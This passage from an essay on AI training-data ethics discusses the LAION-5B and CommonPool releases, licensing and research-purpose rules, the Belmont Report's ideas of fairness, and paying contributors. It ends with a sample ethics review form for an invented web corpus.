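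An ordinary agreement would take almost no effort, though, since the company has only one partner to sign it. The company could also add to the partner's copy a few invented sentences that appear nowhere else. If another developer's model later completed them, the company would have good reason to suspect that the text came from that copy.

### What happened to LAION-5B and CommonPool

LAION-5B, a list of 5 billion links to images with captions, appeared in 2022 with no such controls. Its makers compiled it for research and advised in their paper against using it in deployed systems without carefully investigating how the resulting models behaved. Hong and colleagues recount that the makers of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all acknowledged training on parts of it. Millions of people have used these models. Other researchers later got Stable Diffusion and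 Imagen to produce almost exact copies of training images by entering the original captions.

When one person found pictures from their medical records in LAION's list of image links and wanted them removed, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. The website did store the files, but the list had led developers to them, and the person now had to persuade the website to remove them while copies spread elsewhere.

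In December 2023 LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset after the researcher David Thiel found links to child sexual abuse images in it. In August 2024 it released a version without the links that researchers had identified. Neither step changed models already trained on the dataset or copies already downloaded.

CommonPool was meant as a follow-up, and its makers were more explicit. They said they intended it for academic research and did not condone its use in training deployed models. Yet they released the table of links and captions under a Creative Commons licence, CC-BY-4.0, which permits commercial use if the user credits the source. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded DataComp's collections, including CommonPool, 2.2 million times, with half a million of those downloads in October 2024. A few users mentioned on the project's public pages that they were downloading for a company.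 Outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial model has been trained on CommonPool, because companies seldom disclose their training data.

A company lawyer who read the datasheet and the licence would rely on the licence, because only the licence has legal force. The makers could have chosen a research-only licence, which would have deterred careful companies more than careless ones, but a public download gives the makers no way to tell them apart. Requiring users to apply by name, as BigCode does for its dataset of passwords and email addresses, would have been better protection.

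The licence covered only the table, not the pictures or the people in them. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, a guide for practitioners by Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), includes a checklist item stating that material obtained for research, and anything derived from it, should be used only for research. Anyone reusing such a collection could apply this rule.

EU law is similar. The EDPB's research guidelines presume that reusing personal data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose it was first collected for. The presumption doesn't cover reusing research data for other purposes, so a company that takes a university's corpus for a commercial model has to justify the change of purpose itself. Otherwise, a developer could pay a university to scrape data under the research rules and then take the files.

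### Who bears the risk and who gains

The Belmont Report addresses who ought to receive the benefits of research and bear its burdens. It notes that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, research subjects were largely poor patients on hospital wards, while the better treatments went mainly to patients who could pay. In the Tuskegee study, the government used disadvantaged Black men to study a disease that was not confined to them. The report concludes that research should not unduly involve people from groups unlikely to benefit from its results.

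Scraping doesn't single out the poor in that way, and people who write online may well use the finished model, but they don't all benefit equally. Ungless and colleagues point out that developers often use marginalised people's data without consent or payment, and that language technology tends to work best for varieties of a language associated with white speakers. Someone who writes in another variety contributes text but gets a worse product. The forum's members are better off if the model answers questions about their illness well, and the company could measure that before claiming the benefit.

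A separate complaint is about who profits. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black patient, without her knowledge, and companies later sold products grown from them. Her family objected less to physical injury than to others profiting from cells taken without permission. American rules now require consent forms to state, where relevant, that researchers may use a person's tissue samples for commercial profit and whether the person will share in it, but no similar requirement applies to a person's words.

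Paying people individually works badly at this scale. If 1,200 members of the invented forum agreed to take part, each with the average of 20 posts, and the company paid an invented price of $1 a post, it would owe $24,000 in all, or $20 each. To be paid, members would have to give their bank details to a company from which they had hidden their names. The company would do better to spend the same amount on the forum's hosting and moderation, and to let members use the model free. It should not make the offer so generous that a struggling forum can't afford to refuse.

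### A review form for the invented corpus

The company could run its review with a panel of five: an engineer from another team, a privacy lawyer, a researcher who has studied online communities, and two outsiders, one of them chosen by a patients' association. The company would pay all five, which is a weakness, though university boards also consist largely of the university's own staff. Publishing the completed form would let others judge whether the panel had been too lenient. The answers below use the invented corpus and figures.

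| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the corpus for? | One general-purpose language model, sold for two years from servers the company controls |
| Who could come to harm? | Forum members whose colleagues learn of an illness; relatives named on family blogs; children |
| Does the model need the sensitive pages? | Small test models did worse without patients' posts only on rare illnesses, so the company will approach this forum and leave out the others |
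| Health forum | Delete the 2019 copy; take posts only from members who agree through the moderators, without other people's quotations |
| Politician's site | Take, after removing constituents' details |
| Family blog | Take, without pages that name or describe relatives |
| Other sites | Obey every refusal; publish a searchable list of domains and allow two months for objections |
| What will the software miss? | About 1 million health pages and 6 million names and other identifiers |
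| Can people withdraw? | Fully until training starts; afterwards from the files, the next model and, through filters, the current model's answers |
| Who else gets a copy? | One partner, under an agreement that bars other uses and sets a deletion date |
| Who gains? | The company and its customers; forum members get free access, and the company pays the forum's running costs |
| Wider effects of the model | Not weighed here; a separate committee considers them before sale |
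| Decision | Approved on condition that the 2019 copy is gone and two panel members have checked samples of the pages the filters kept |
| Who can stop the work? | The panel, by majority vote; executives who overrule it must publish their reasons |
| When must it come back? | For any new model, partner, purpose or change of method |
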